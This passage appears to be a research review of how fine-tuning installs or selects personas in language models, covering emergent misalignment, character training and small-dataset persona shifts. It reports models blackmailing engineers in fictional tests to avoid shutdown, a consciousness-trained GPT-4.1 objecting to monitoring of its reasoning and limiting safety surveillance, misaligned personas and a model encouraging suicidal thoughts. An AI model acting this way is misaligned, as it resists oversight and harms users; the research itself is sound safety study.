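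So a model can lack refusals without having a malicious character, and it can acquire that character even when it has no safety tuning to lose. Both findings favour the view that training selects an existing character over the view that it erodes safety tuning. They also suggest that a trait can be largely separate from a model's refusals. However, the helpful-only model is an imperfect substitute for a model whose safety tuning has been removed, because OpenAI trained it from the start to answer everything, whereas the other kind first learned to refuse and then lost the ability.

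In reinforcement learning, safety training did reduce misalignment. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers, it became misaligned, and a helpful-only version without safety training became substantially more so. The training signal was a single score per answer, which carries far less information than a written example. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In their written reasoning, some of the misaligned models referred to themselves as something other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy persona".

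Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o, already trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on harmless data. They reported that a few hundred examples were enough to reverse the misalignment. In one run, 35 batches of four secure-code answers cut the misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of batches of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, though health is unrelated to code. Such easy transfer between subjects looks more like a switch of character than the relearning of separate habits.

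The speed of the recovery is hard to explain under the strict version of the theory. If the odds really accumulated example by example, each harmless answer would have to count for dozens of times as much as each insecure one, and fine-tuning evidently does not work that way. The recovery was also incomplete in some cases. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so its general misalignment had faded faster than the coding habit that produced it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on as many as 10,000 harmless chat examples, and 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when they asked it to format its replies like code.

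### Training that reaches beyond the Assistant

If post-training only selected the Assistant's character, it should not change the model's other writing. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude continues text that is not a conversation, the results look much like a base model's, though they describe two exceptions.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message proposing a coin toss. Heads meant an easy probability problem, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Although the model was writing the user's words, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model behind it gave the two outcomes about equal probability. In another test, the researchers gave Claude the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in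 the text. It changed the subject every time.

The anthrax result is relevant to what refusal removal might do. Marks and colleagues suggest that some safety training may act more like a content filter on everything the model writes than like a trait of the Assistant. Removing such a filter could leave the character intact. The line between filter and character may not be clear-cut, though, because in the coin toss a preference leaked into the user's message, and most people would count a preference as part of character.

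### Switching characters or damaging them

Saying that training "selects" a character implies that the other characters remain available and undamaged. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep each one consistent. They call this damage persona-model collapse.

The researchers took four large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and compared each with one copy trained on insecure code and another trained on secure code. They asked every version to play 100 different people, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each of them. Each character rated every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. The characters GPT-4o played became cruder and more absolute in their judgements after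 training on either kind of code. The original model chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

They had also become less consistent. Costa and Vicente define robustness as

R = 1 / σ̄,

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the ten repeated answers. Averaged over the four models, robustness fell by 75% after insecure code. But it also fell by 60% after secure code, which contains nothing harmful. Most of the loss therefore comes from fine-tuning of this kind in general. The gap between the two figures is somewhat larger than it looks, because R is a reciprocal. A 75% fall means that the spread of answers has quadrupled, and a 60% fall means that it has grown two and a half times. The instability also took different forms. After secure code, the answers that varied mostly moved by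 a single point on the scale, whereas after insecure code they more often moved by two or more.

Part of the damage in the control may come from overly aggressive training. On ordinary open questions, the coherence of Qwen3, one of the four models, fell from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100 after training on secure code, a lower score than after insecure code. In a further test on two Qwen models with gentler settings, correct medical advice reduced robustness by only 26%, against 38% to 47% for harmful datasets. But poor training settings cannot explain all of the damage, since GPT-4o stayed highly coherent and still lost much of its consistency in character. It could also still follow instructions, making no mistakes in 300 trials of a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

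Costa and Vicente then looked for the damage inside Qwen3. They gave each version 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many independent directions the resulting activations varied along, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, PR equals k. Moving every character towards malice by the same amount would leave the ratio unchanged, so a fall indicates that the characters have become less distinct. In the last layer it was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model, about seven percentage points more than the fall after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the difference between the two was only half a point, and the comparison rests on one training run of each kind.

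Costa and Vicente say that collapse and selection can happen together, and the evidence suggests that they do. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by subtracting one feature, which should not work if collapse were the whole explanation. Costa and Vicente reply that this toxic persona feature might itself reflect a failure to keep characters coherent. They also found that most of the models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly everything, a poor match for the original models playing toxic people, which rated care and fairness low. As a cleaner test, they propose repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to preserve its original answers in character, then checking whether the Assistant still turns malicious.

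The secure-code control is the more worrying result for someone who wants to install a harmless trait. It suggests that fine-tuning can make a model's other characters less distinct even when nothing in the data is objectionable. A user who later asks the model to play someone else may get a less vivid performance than before the fine-tuning.

### A persona that misdescribes itself

A single malicious character might be expected to describe itself as malicious, or at least to describe itself the same way whatever training brought it out. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They then showed each copy descriptions of a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more. The copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme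 sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned system every time.

The second group behaved no better than the first. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 350 questions and kept the worst. That answer was harmful for 97% of questions with the model trained on security advice, 92% with the one trained on legal advice, and 65% with the insecure-code model. These models also tended not to recognize their harmful answers as typical of them. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful. The financial-advice model picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time.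 Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

Marks and colleagues never claimed that the Assistant is one coherent persona, so these results do not refute them. Their theory can also accommodate a character who does harm and claims to be good, since such characters are common in fiction. But a theory that fits both harmful characters who admit what they are and those who deny it predicts very little about self-description. Weckauff and colleagues suggest an explanation that does not rely on characters. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the direction in the activations that tracked harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the one that tracked self-assessment, so training could shift activations along one with little change along the other. If that holds for harmless traits as well, it would help to explain why models' self-reports match their behaviour so poorly.

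## The view that stable character takes extended training

Some of the models in that experiment gave harmful answers but described themselves as well behaved. Researchers who think that character takes extended training would expect this from narrow fine-tuning. They think a small set of examples changes a model's behavior only in situations like those in the examples and leaves its old character in place. In their view, a model would need examples from many situations, practice describing itself, and reinforcement until it shows the new traits by default to develop a stable character.

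Maiya and colleagues compare the difference to that between an actor's behaviour on stage and off it. They reason that a trait learned deeply enough should replace the assistant's default behaviour and so remain even when a user tells the model to stop playing a role.

Anthropic's experience with its Claude 4 models gives the view some practical support. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in the safety training. The training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, but in the tests the models used software tools on their own. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the story gave the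 AI a name other than Claude, as one might expect if its trained character depended on the name.

Emergent misalignment is the obvious difficulty for this view, because training GPT-4o on a few thousand narrow examples also changed its behavior on questions far removed from them. But most of its answers to unrelated questions were not misaligned, so such training can evidently spread a trait widely without making it reliable.

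### From ten sentences to 14 million tokens

The best-documented method of this kind is Maiya and colleagues' Open Character Training, an open version of what AI companies do in private. They started from instruction-tuned versions of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and trained each one separately on 11 personas. For each persona, they went through three stages:

1. They wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona begins "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". They revised the wording after testing early versions of the models.
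2. They trained the model to imitate a teacher, a step called distillation. The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, had the constitution in its prompt and answered thousands of questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then trained it to favour the teacher's answers over its own. The questions came from the LIMA set and from a new list aimed at each statement in the constitution.
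3. They had the distilled model write further training text about itself, a step they call introspection. It answered ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on all 12,000 transcripts.

In the second stage, the main term that training tries to minimise is

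loss = −log σ( β [ log π(c)/π₀(c) − log π(d)/π₀(d) ] ).

Here c is the teacher's in-character answer and d is the small model's default answer. π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is a constant (here 0.1), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when c becomes more likely or d becomes less likely, so the model learns both to adopt the new manner and to avoid its old one. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples teaches the model to avoid its old manner only indirectly.

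The researchers provided the constitution while the models generated the text and removed it before training, so that the trained models would show the persona without a reminder. Some of the self-written text still restates the constitution. One biography by the nonchalant Llama expands the model's name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and lists eight guiding principles.

The ten statements only specify the character. The model is trained into it on about 6 million tokens in the distillation stage and 8 million in the introspection stage, together nearly 19 times the size of the whole LIMA set. Open Character Training is therefore no evidence that ten sentences can give a model a lasting character. The ten sentences alone could be used as a prompt, but Maiya and colleagues found that prompted personas often reverted to the usual helpful assistant when users told them to stop playing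 a role. The fully trained personas resisted this best on average.

### Scoring the traits a model chooses

Instead of using questionnaires, Maiya and colleagues measured what they call revealed preferences. They gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", drawn at random from a list of about 150. The model had to adopt one of them while answering an ordinary user request, without saying which. A judge model then read the answer and decided which trait it showed. After 25,000 such rounds, the researchers gave each trait an Elo score, as in chess rankings. If traits A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the model should choose A with probability

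P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A trait with a lead of 400 points should win ten times out of eleven.

The three models differed noticeably before character training. Qwen leaned towards methodical and formal answers, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma often chose to be excitable or even anxious. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.44. It rose to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, which describes a gentle assistant that cares for all living beings. The scores also spread out, which means the models chose more consistently. Traits opposed to the constitution, such as arrogance, became less common, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour.

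The rise to 0.87 is impressive, but GLM 4.5 Air may account for some of it. All three models learned from its answers, so they may have converged partly on GLM's way of being loving. GLM was also the judge, and may have recognised its own style in their answers. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using model judges risks bias and circularity, and call for human raters. *EigenBench* (2025), which has a group of models judge one another's answers against a written constitution, provides some outside support. It tested the loving version of Llama and concluded that the training had worked.

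### What the self-written transcripts add

To test whether the third stage makes a persona more stable, Maiya and colleagues began conversations with an answer from the original model, which had no persona training. They then prompted a trained model with "Tell me more". If its persona depends on context, the trained model should return to the tone of the first answer. A separate classifier tried to identify the persona from the second answer. The researchers measured the classifier's performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications.

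| Model | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A judge model also rated the fully trained versions more coherent than the distilled ones in 75% to 88% of comparisons. One informal example suggests that introspection can change habits that distillation leaves in place. The original Llama kept writing haiku about winter and moonlight. After distillation, the humorous version still wrote about snowflakes, but after introspection it compared its thoughts to popcorn.

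These results show that more training helped, but they don't show that self-description was the reason. The fully trained models were trained on another 8 million tokens, and the researchers did not compare them with models given the same amount of ordinary in-character conversation. The type of conversation may also matter, since each distillation example had one question and one answer, whereas the introspection data included 2,000 long dialogues. Thirty dialogues had been enough to make LIMA much better at conversation, so some of the gain on a second turn could come from practice with second turns.

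*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 study of the same method, suggests that a trait's strength and its stability develop at different rates. The study tracked a model during training on the loving constitution and found much of the gain already present partway through distillation. Some intermediate versions scored higher than the final distilled one, although the model scored highest after introspection. A fairly short run could therefore seem long enough if researchers test only whether a trait is present, when a longer run would make the trait more likely to withstand an out-of-character turn.

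### Reasons, variety and reinforcement

Extended training could mean more examples or richer ones, and experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that richness matters more. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which an AI declined to do something unethical in situations much like those in their tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the answers so that the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

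The researchers then matched that result with just 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The quality of the answers was essential, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of Claude's intended character. Demonstrations alone therefore do seem to be a weak way to install a disposition, as this view holds, but the amount of text is a poor measure of how well the training will work.

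Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. But these models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the model is still not fully attached to the Claude persona.

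Another company combined a small set of examples with a long period of reinforcement learning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained a large open model to keep its identity as a helpful assistant called Beam. In the supervised fine-tuning of the model that taught Beam its values, examples about identity made up 0.48% of the transcripts and 0.01% of the tokens. Reinforcement learning then rewarded that model for keeping the identity, including when users tried to persuade it to adopt a different one.

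Reflection AI also gives an equation for how reinforcement learning changes the frequency of a behaviour. Let π be the share of answers that show the behaviour and L its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)). Then

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant of the training set-up and g measures how much better the behaviour is rewarded than the alternatives. If a behaviour never occurs, π is zero and reinforcement has nothing to work on. If it occurs in 1% of answers, its log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly than if it occurs in half of them. A few examples that make a trait occasionally appear could therefore save a great deal of later training.

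The equation also implies that a behaviour that doesn't affect the reward should stay about as common as it was. A harmless sense of humour might therefore survive long reinforcement learning on something else. This is only an extrapolation, since Reflection AI tested the equation on rewards and on faults such as unnecessary formatting, and Beam's "identity" is mostly a name and a role.

### A preference that appears in the user's words

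If post-training changed only how the model plays the Assistant, it should have little effect on the model's predictions of what other people will write. Marks and colleagues had already found an exception in Claude, which favoured the harmless outcome of a coin toss when completing a user's message. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on 13 open models and their base versions.

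Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones. Each pair appeared in four versions, which swapped the order of the tasks and the meaning of heads and tails, so that a general tendency to write "heads" would cancel out. Over the 400 prompts, Nguyen calculated

bias = average of [P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome)],

which is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for a model certain of the harmless outcome.

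The base models stayed near zero at every size, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Most instruction-tuned versions had a positive bias, which tended to grow with size. It was 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.24 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.58 in Qwen 2.5 32B. Gemma 3 4B had a slight bias the other way, which Nguyen could not explain. Standard post-training corrects only the assistant's words, so the models had not been directly trained to predict such users.

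The bias seems to come from the Assistant's own preferences. Nguyen asked six of the models directly which task in each pair they would rather do. The harmful tasks they most disfavoured also tended to produce the largest bias in the coin toss, with a correlation of 0.62 across tasks.

Nguyen could see when the bias arose in Olmo 3.1 32B because its developers released a version from every stage of training. The bias was 0.10 in the base model, barely changed during supervised fine-tuning, and rose to 0.40 when the developers trained the model on preferred and rejected chat answers. A related reasoning model went through the same stages, but its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning, and it never acquired the bias. The subject of the training data therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of stages.

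### Building or selecting

The preference is almost absent from base models and appears late in post-training, which suggests that training built it. The selection view also predicts a result near zero in base models, because they do not yet have an Assistant whose preferences could show. Inside the base Olmo model, Nguyen measured a bias towards the harmless task that rose to 0.31 in the later layers before the final layers cancelled most of it. Supervised fine-tuning erased this bias, and preference training brought it back at about twice the strength. The base model already represented something like the preference, although post-training substantially reworked it.

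Nguyen offers two explanations for the bias in the user's words. The Assistant may still be a character that also affects the model's predictions about other people. Or post-training may have changed the predictor itself, so that no neutral simulator remains beneath the character. The results fit both. Nguyen suggests testing models trained with other personas, such as those from Open Character Training, to see whether the bias changes with the persona.

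The experiment also doesn't show that the preference needs extended training, because Nguyen did not vary the amount. Small adapters trained on bad advice about finance and extreme sports reversed the bias in Llama 3.1 8B, to −0.17 and −0.14, but only weakened it in the larger Qwen models.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a position between building a new persona and selecting an existing one. In this view, post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people's personas learned in pretraining, though the combination may be new. This position fits the evidence better than either extreme. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the activations that tracks how closely a model keeps to its Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues point out that the same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. They add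 that post-trained models also have some new representations, and that researchers may notice the ones from pretraining more often because those are easier to interpret.

Extended post-training does not guarantee stability either. In *The Assistant Axis*, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from the Assistant persona during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

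### Training one trait moves others

Character training can change traits that the constitution does not mention. *Side Effects of Character Training* took versions of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on each of the 11 constitutions and scored every version against all 11. The models answered moral dilemmas, and the EigenBench method had them compare one another's answers, with three leading commercial models added to the group. The method summarises the comparisons in a matrix T, where T_ij is the weight that judge i gives to model j. It then finds scores t that satisfy

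t = tT,

so that judges with higher scores count for more. The scores go onto a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference.

On average, training on a constitution raised a model's score on that constitution by 156 points, or about two and a half times. The gains ranged from 15 points for goodness to 241 for sycophancy. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score. The paper's explanation is that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, so almost any further change was likely to make it less so. If so, the loss is damage to existing training, much like the loss of consistency Costa and Vicente found after training on harmless code.

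The sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The misaligned model also gained 52 points on sarcasm, and models trained on harmful advice scored higher on sarcasm too. Wang and colleagues had found sarcasm among the features linked to misalignment in GPT-4o. Because the traits seem to occur together, this is better evidence for selection than for building traits separately.

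But the misalignment scores may exaggerate the danger. In one dilemma, an AI must decide whether to hide its growing control over a city's traffic. The sarcastic model begins "Oh yes!" and then ridicules the idea as Orwellian. A judge that misses the irony could mistake this for support. The scoring method also gives more weight to judges that score well on the constitution, and the paper concedes that the most misaligned models may not be good judges of anything.

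Training the model to be sarcastic raised its misalignment score, but prompting it to be sarcastic did not, so prompted personas do not reliably predict the side effects of trained ones. The researchers also combined three trained personas with three prompts. Of the variation in scores due to training or prompting, training accounted for 95% on the loving constitution but only 43% on the misalignment constitution, where a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned and sarcastic behaviour. The same training method can therefore produce a robust trait or a fragile one, perhaps depending on whether the trait agrees with the model's earlier training.

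Other experiments on character training have had mixed results. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), some character-trained versions of a small OpenAI model took harmful actions somewhat more often in agent tasks. In *Context Awareness*, most character-trained personas made models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

### What the three views predict

The views overlap, and their defenders have not taken a position on every question, so some of these predictions are inferences from their arguments.

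| Question | Post-training adds a thin layer of style | Training selects an existing character | Stable character takes extended training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much data does a trait need? | A few hundred consistent examples, with little gain from more | Very little, if the examples are distinctive and the character was common enough in pretraining | A little for a costume; thousands of varied examples, or fewer rich ones, for a stable trait |
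| How durable is it? | Another small set in a different style can replace it | It lasts until new examples or a strong prompt point to another character | A costume slips in unfamiliar situations; a trait trained in many situations resists prompts and later training |
| Does it survive refusal removal? | Humour and terseness should; caution may not | It should, unless the character depended partly on refusing | A widely trained trait should; one learned together with refusals may weaken |
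| Where is it located? | In small changes to how the model chooses its words, especially at the start of an answer | Along directions that already exist in the base model | In changes spread through the network, some of them new, that can also affect text outside the Assistant's answers |

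## How little training data changes a model's personality

No controlled study has shown that a few sentences of training can give a language model a new personality. The smallest training set with good evidence of changing a model's personality contained 80 examples. Sets of 60 to 600 examples have produced remarkable changes, including whole characters that no single example describes. However, the same set may change one model greatly and barely affect another.

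### Eighty answers and a matched control

In OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), researchers chose eight sensitive topics and decided how a model should respond to each, for example by opposing violence and not diagnosing illnesses. They wrote 80 questions with answers, each sample 40 to 340 words long, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on them. They also trained control models on a set of similar size and writing style. Three people rated each of the models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 samples scored best, and the effect was greater in larger models.

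This is good evidence because the control rules out the possibility that any small set of well-written answers would have had the same effect. But the result is narrower than a change of personality. The test questions covered the same eight topics as the training set, and the researchers revised the set based on their evaluations, which may have fitted it to the test. GPT-3 was also a base model with no assistant character to displace, so an instruction-tuned model might need more examples.

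Lulla and colleagues trained on only 36 questionnaire items, and the personality change extended beyond those items. Because each item directly describes the trait it measures, 36 of them may have as much effect as a much larger number of ordinary conversations.

### Sixty-six questionnaire statements

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* also used questionnaire items, but to make models safer. The researchers took 66 short statements from a public bank of personality items, all about undesirable conduct or moods, such as "I insult people" and "I leave things unfinished". They trained Qwen3-8B to answer each one with "I do not agree with this statement".

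They did this with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations while it learns. At each step, an automatic search spends 16 rounds looking for a change δ to the activations that would make the model agree with the statement. The researchers then update the model four times so that it disagrees in spite of the change. In symbols, training minimises

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x) + δ, y),

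where f(x) is the activations for statement x, y is the desired answer and ε limits the size of the disturbance. They stopped after 30 steps, or 120 updates to the model, because it began to lose ability beyond that point.

The training set contains no mention of harmful requests, yet afterwards the model almost never answered one, whether the researchers asked directly or used any of five methods to get round refusals. Its scores on knowledge and maths tests barely changed. Mistral 7B, which started with weaker safety tuning, went from answering 79% of direct harmful requests to 33% after only eight training steps.

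The controls make it harder to attribute the model's refusals to the personality content. The researchers repeated the training with the answers inverted, so that the model learned to agree that it insults people and to deny that it helps them. They also tried shuffling the answers and using statements about traits unrelated to safety, such as an interest in art. All of these versions eventually stopped answering harmful requests too, but their abilities declined severely. When each version answered about 5% of direct harmful requests, the original scored at least 19% higher than any other on a short knowledge test.

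A model can become hard to misuse without learning good character. The version that learned to call itself rude and careless also stopped giving harmful answers, perhaps because it could no longer give useful ones. The content and consistency of the statements mainly affected how much the training damaged the model.

General reluctance may also explain part of the result. The trained model refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 53% before training. This increase was modest; when the researchers used the same method to train on thousands of harmful requests instead, the refusal rate reached 99%. The training prompt included a sentence allowing the model to refuse, but removing it made little difference.

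The study shows that 66 short statements can change a model's behaviour on a subject they never mention. It is not evidence that the statements gave the model the traits they describe, because the researchers did not test whether it had become more agreeable, conscientious or calm.

### Harmless facts that bring out a character

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) looked directly for changes in character. Their training set of archaic bird names had only 208 entries, all from an 1838 book. According to Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona after this training, while open-weight models showed a much weaker effect.

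Similarly, the 90 biographical answers that gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Hitler are harmless, but the persona they produce also affects replies about ethics and everyday life. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* explains that no single fact in such a set identifies the person, so the model has to combine them. A related set described in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) contains only numbers matched with places. For instance, the model learns to answer "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk, when asked for a place related to the number 91. The trained model then brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history without being asked.

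These results fit the selection view well, because the examples contain clues to a character but don't show how that character talks about anything else. They fit the thin-layer view less well, because a list of birds has hardly any style to copy.

About ten facts in a prompt can change a model's personality without any training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers. After about ten, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. As they added facts, the probability that the model adopted the persona followed an S-shaped curve, which fits the odds calculation from the selection view. But the facts affect the model only while they remain in the prompt, so this is no evidence that training on ten facts would give a model a lasting character.

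It is less clear how much of the effect depends on the particular person. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave Qwen 3 8B facts about one historical figure (matched facts), a mixture of facts about 14 others, or neutral facts about things like Antarctica. A measure taken from the model's activations tracked how far the model favoured positions people held in the past. It rose by 0.88 with matched facts, 0.67 with mixed facts (about three-quarters as much) and 0.33 with neutral ones. In another comparison, though, only the matched facts had a clear effect.

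Such sets have had limited effects on small open models. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B on 600 requests for a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with archaic bird names. A judge model, which the researchers found lenient, then classified at most 10% of the models' replies to general questions as showing a 19th-century persona. In *Weird Generalization is Weirdly Brittle*, Wanner, Collison and colleagues (2026) found that simple measures, such as adding context to the prompt or making generic changes to the training, weakened such effects.

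### Training a model to claim that it is conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which it claims to be conscious and have feelings but still describes itself as an AI. They then tested it for 20 preferences that the training set does not mention.

Many of the model's attitudes shifted. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, said it wanted a lasting memory and more autonomy, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said it deserved moral consideration. It also spoke more often of empathy for people. Its attitudes toward having a body and toward testers deliberately attacking it did not clearly change.

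Training changed some of the model's actions as well as its statements. When a simulated user asked for help with a proposal to analyse models' reasoning for safety, the trained model sometimes added clauses limiting this surveillance. It did so openly and only when asked to contribute, and it kept helping with tasks it described as conflicting with its preferences. However, the main tests rely on the model's statements about itself, which are weak evidence of how it behaves.

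To narrow down the cause, Chua and colleagues trained other copies of GPT-4.1 to deny being conscious, to claim to be a toaster, and to claim to be a conscious human. The human version behaved somewhat differently from the version that claimed to be a conscious AI, so the shift was not simply an imitation of people. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less. Prompting the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than the training did.

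On the selection view, the new preferences would be part of the character of a conscious AI, which the model learned from its pretraining text. A more modest explanation is that training a model to talk about its feelings on one subject makes it more likely to do so on others. Either way, the 600 examples changed opinions that did not appear in them. *What happens when a model thinks it is AGI* reports another broad shift in the same three models after training on 600 questions and answers that claimed the models were artificial general intelligence.

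### Rewarding a model for not calling itself an AI

*What am I, if not an AI?* reports what happened when training ruled out one identity without supplying another, whereas the researchers in the earlier experiments had some character or claim in mind. Two small instruction-tuned models answered about 200 questions probing their identity, and GPT-5.4 mini scored the replies. Avoiding any reference to being an AI counted for 60% of the score, and engagement and coherence for 20% each. Reinforcement learning then favoured the higher-scoring replies.

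Mistral 7B described itself as Maria, a Catholic American woman, usually an immigrant or the child of immigrants. When the experimenter sampled its replies more randomly, the name and country of origin sometimes varied, but the rest of the character mostly stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B described itself as a different person each time, most often an outdoorsy, working-class American, such as a park ranger called Emily. When asked what it was, if not human, Mistral always answered that it was a house cat.

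Maria's consistency is less impressive than it sounds because the experimenter sampled many conversations from a single trained model, and another training run might have produced a different character. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, also influenced the result. Before the experimenter rewarded engagement, the models settled on flat denials and evasions. Afterwards, Mistral nearly always mentioned details of its life before giving an opinion. The reward favours the character that the judge rates as most engaging and least like a machine, which may not be the one Mistral would otherwise have been most likely to adopt.

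The training also made both models more direct than their originals on 40 political, social and factual questions, and moved them towards progressive positions on most topics. Much of this could come from losing the assistant's habit of neutrality, since a model that stops hedging has to take a position.

The figure of 200 questions understates the amount of training, because in reinforcement learning the model writes several replies to each question and every scored reply is more training data. The same applies to the 90 questions used in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), a better-controlled experiment. It rewarded five small models for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness in their answers, with the original version of each model judging the replies. It repeated the training five times from different random starting points, and each time also trained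 a matching copy with the reward reversed.

All five models learned to express feelings more strongly. Compared with the reverse-trained copies, they were also less sycophantic on questions designed to invite flattery and less biased when a question contained enough information to answer it, but they did worse on a test of truthfulness. Reversing the reward controls for the general degradation that fine-tuning causes, but it cannot show which copy changed. A model may look less sycophantic only because its machine-like, reverse-trained copy became more so.

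### Whether style alone changes dispositions

Swearing is a convenient test of this question because a researcher can add profanity to a text without changing its facts or advice. In an informal experiment, an independent researcher had Llama 3.1 8B write short accounts of Wikipedia topics and used another model to rewrite them with frequent swearing. The researcher kept only the rewrites that two models both judged free of slurs, invented claims and hostility to the reader, which left about 2,000 examples. The researcher trained one copy of Llama on these and another on the clean accounts, then asked both copies the questions from the insecure-code study of emergent misalignment.

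A judge model rated many of the swearing copy's answers as misaligned, partly because of their profanity, which it had been instructed to accept. The researcher therefore read the 75 worst-rated answers and found ten that were clearly malicious and two that were merely selfish. The comparison copy gave no malicious answers. When offered one wish, the swearing copy once asked for help tracking down a woman who had walked out. Other answers were blunt or bad-tempered, or proposed sweeping left-wing policies. The researcher thought they all sounded like the sort of person who swears a lot.

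Training on style alone therefore seems able to shift a model's dispositions toward those that ordinary text associates with the style. The evidence is thin, because one person made nearly all the judgements about a single small model. The swearing copy was also less coherent, so some of its odder answers are hard to interpret.

Other training sets meant to teach a manner of speaking show little about dispositions. *TINY_SCHILLER* (2026) trained a model of half a billion parameters on Schiller's German plays, then spent three minutes adapting it to one character with 127 examples. The demonstration had no controls, and the model had already seen 7,454 other examples from the plays. *InterviewSim* (2026) gives a better idea of what a larger set adds. It trained a separate adapter for each of 100 people, using about 1,375 interview answers per person. Compared with a prompt containing 100 of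 the person's answers, training raised similarity to the person's manner from 74.8% to 77.8%, but it also raised the rate of factual contradictions from 13.8% to 16.6%.

### Questions and answers against plain documents

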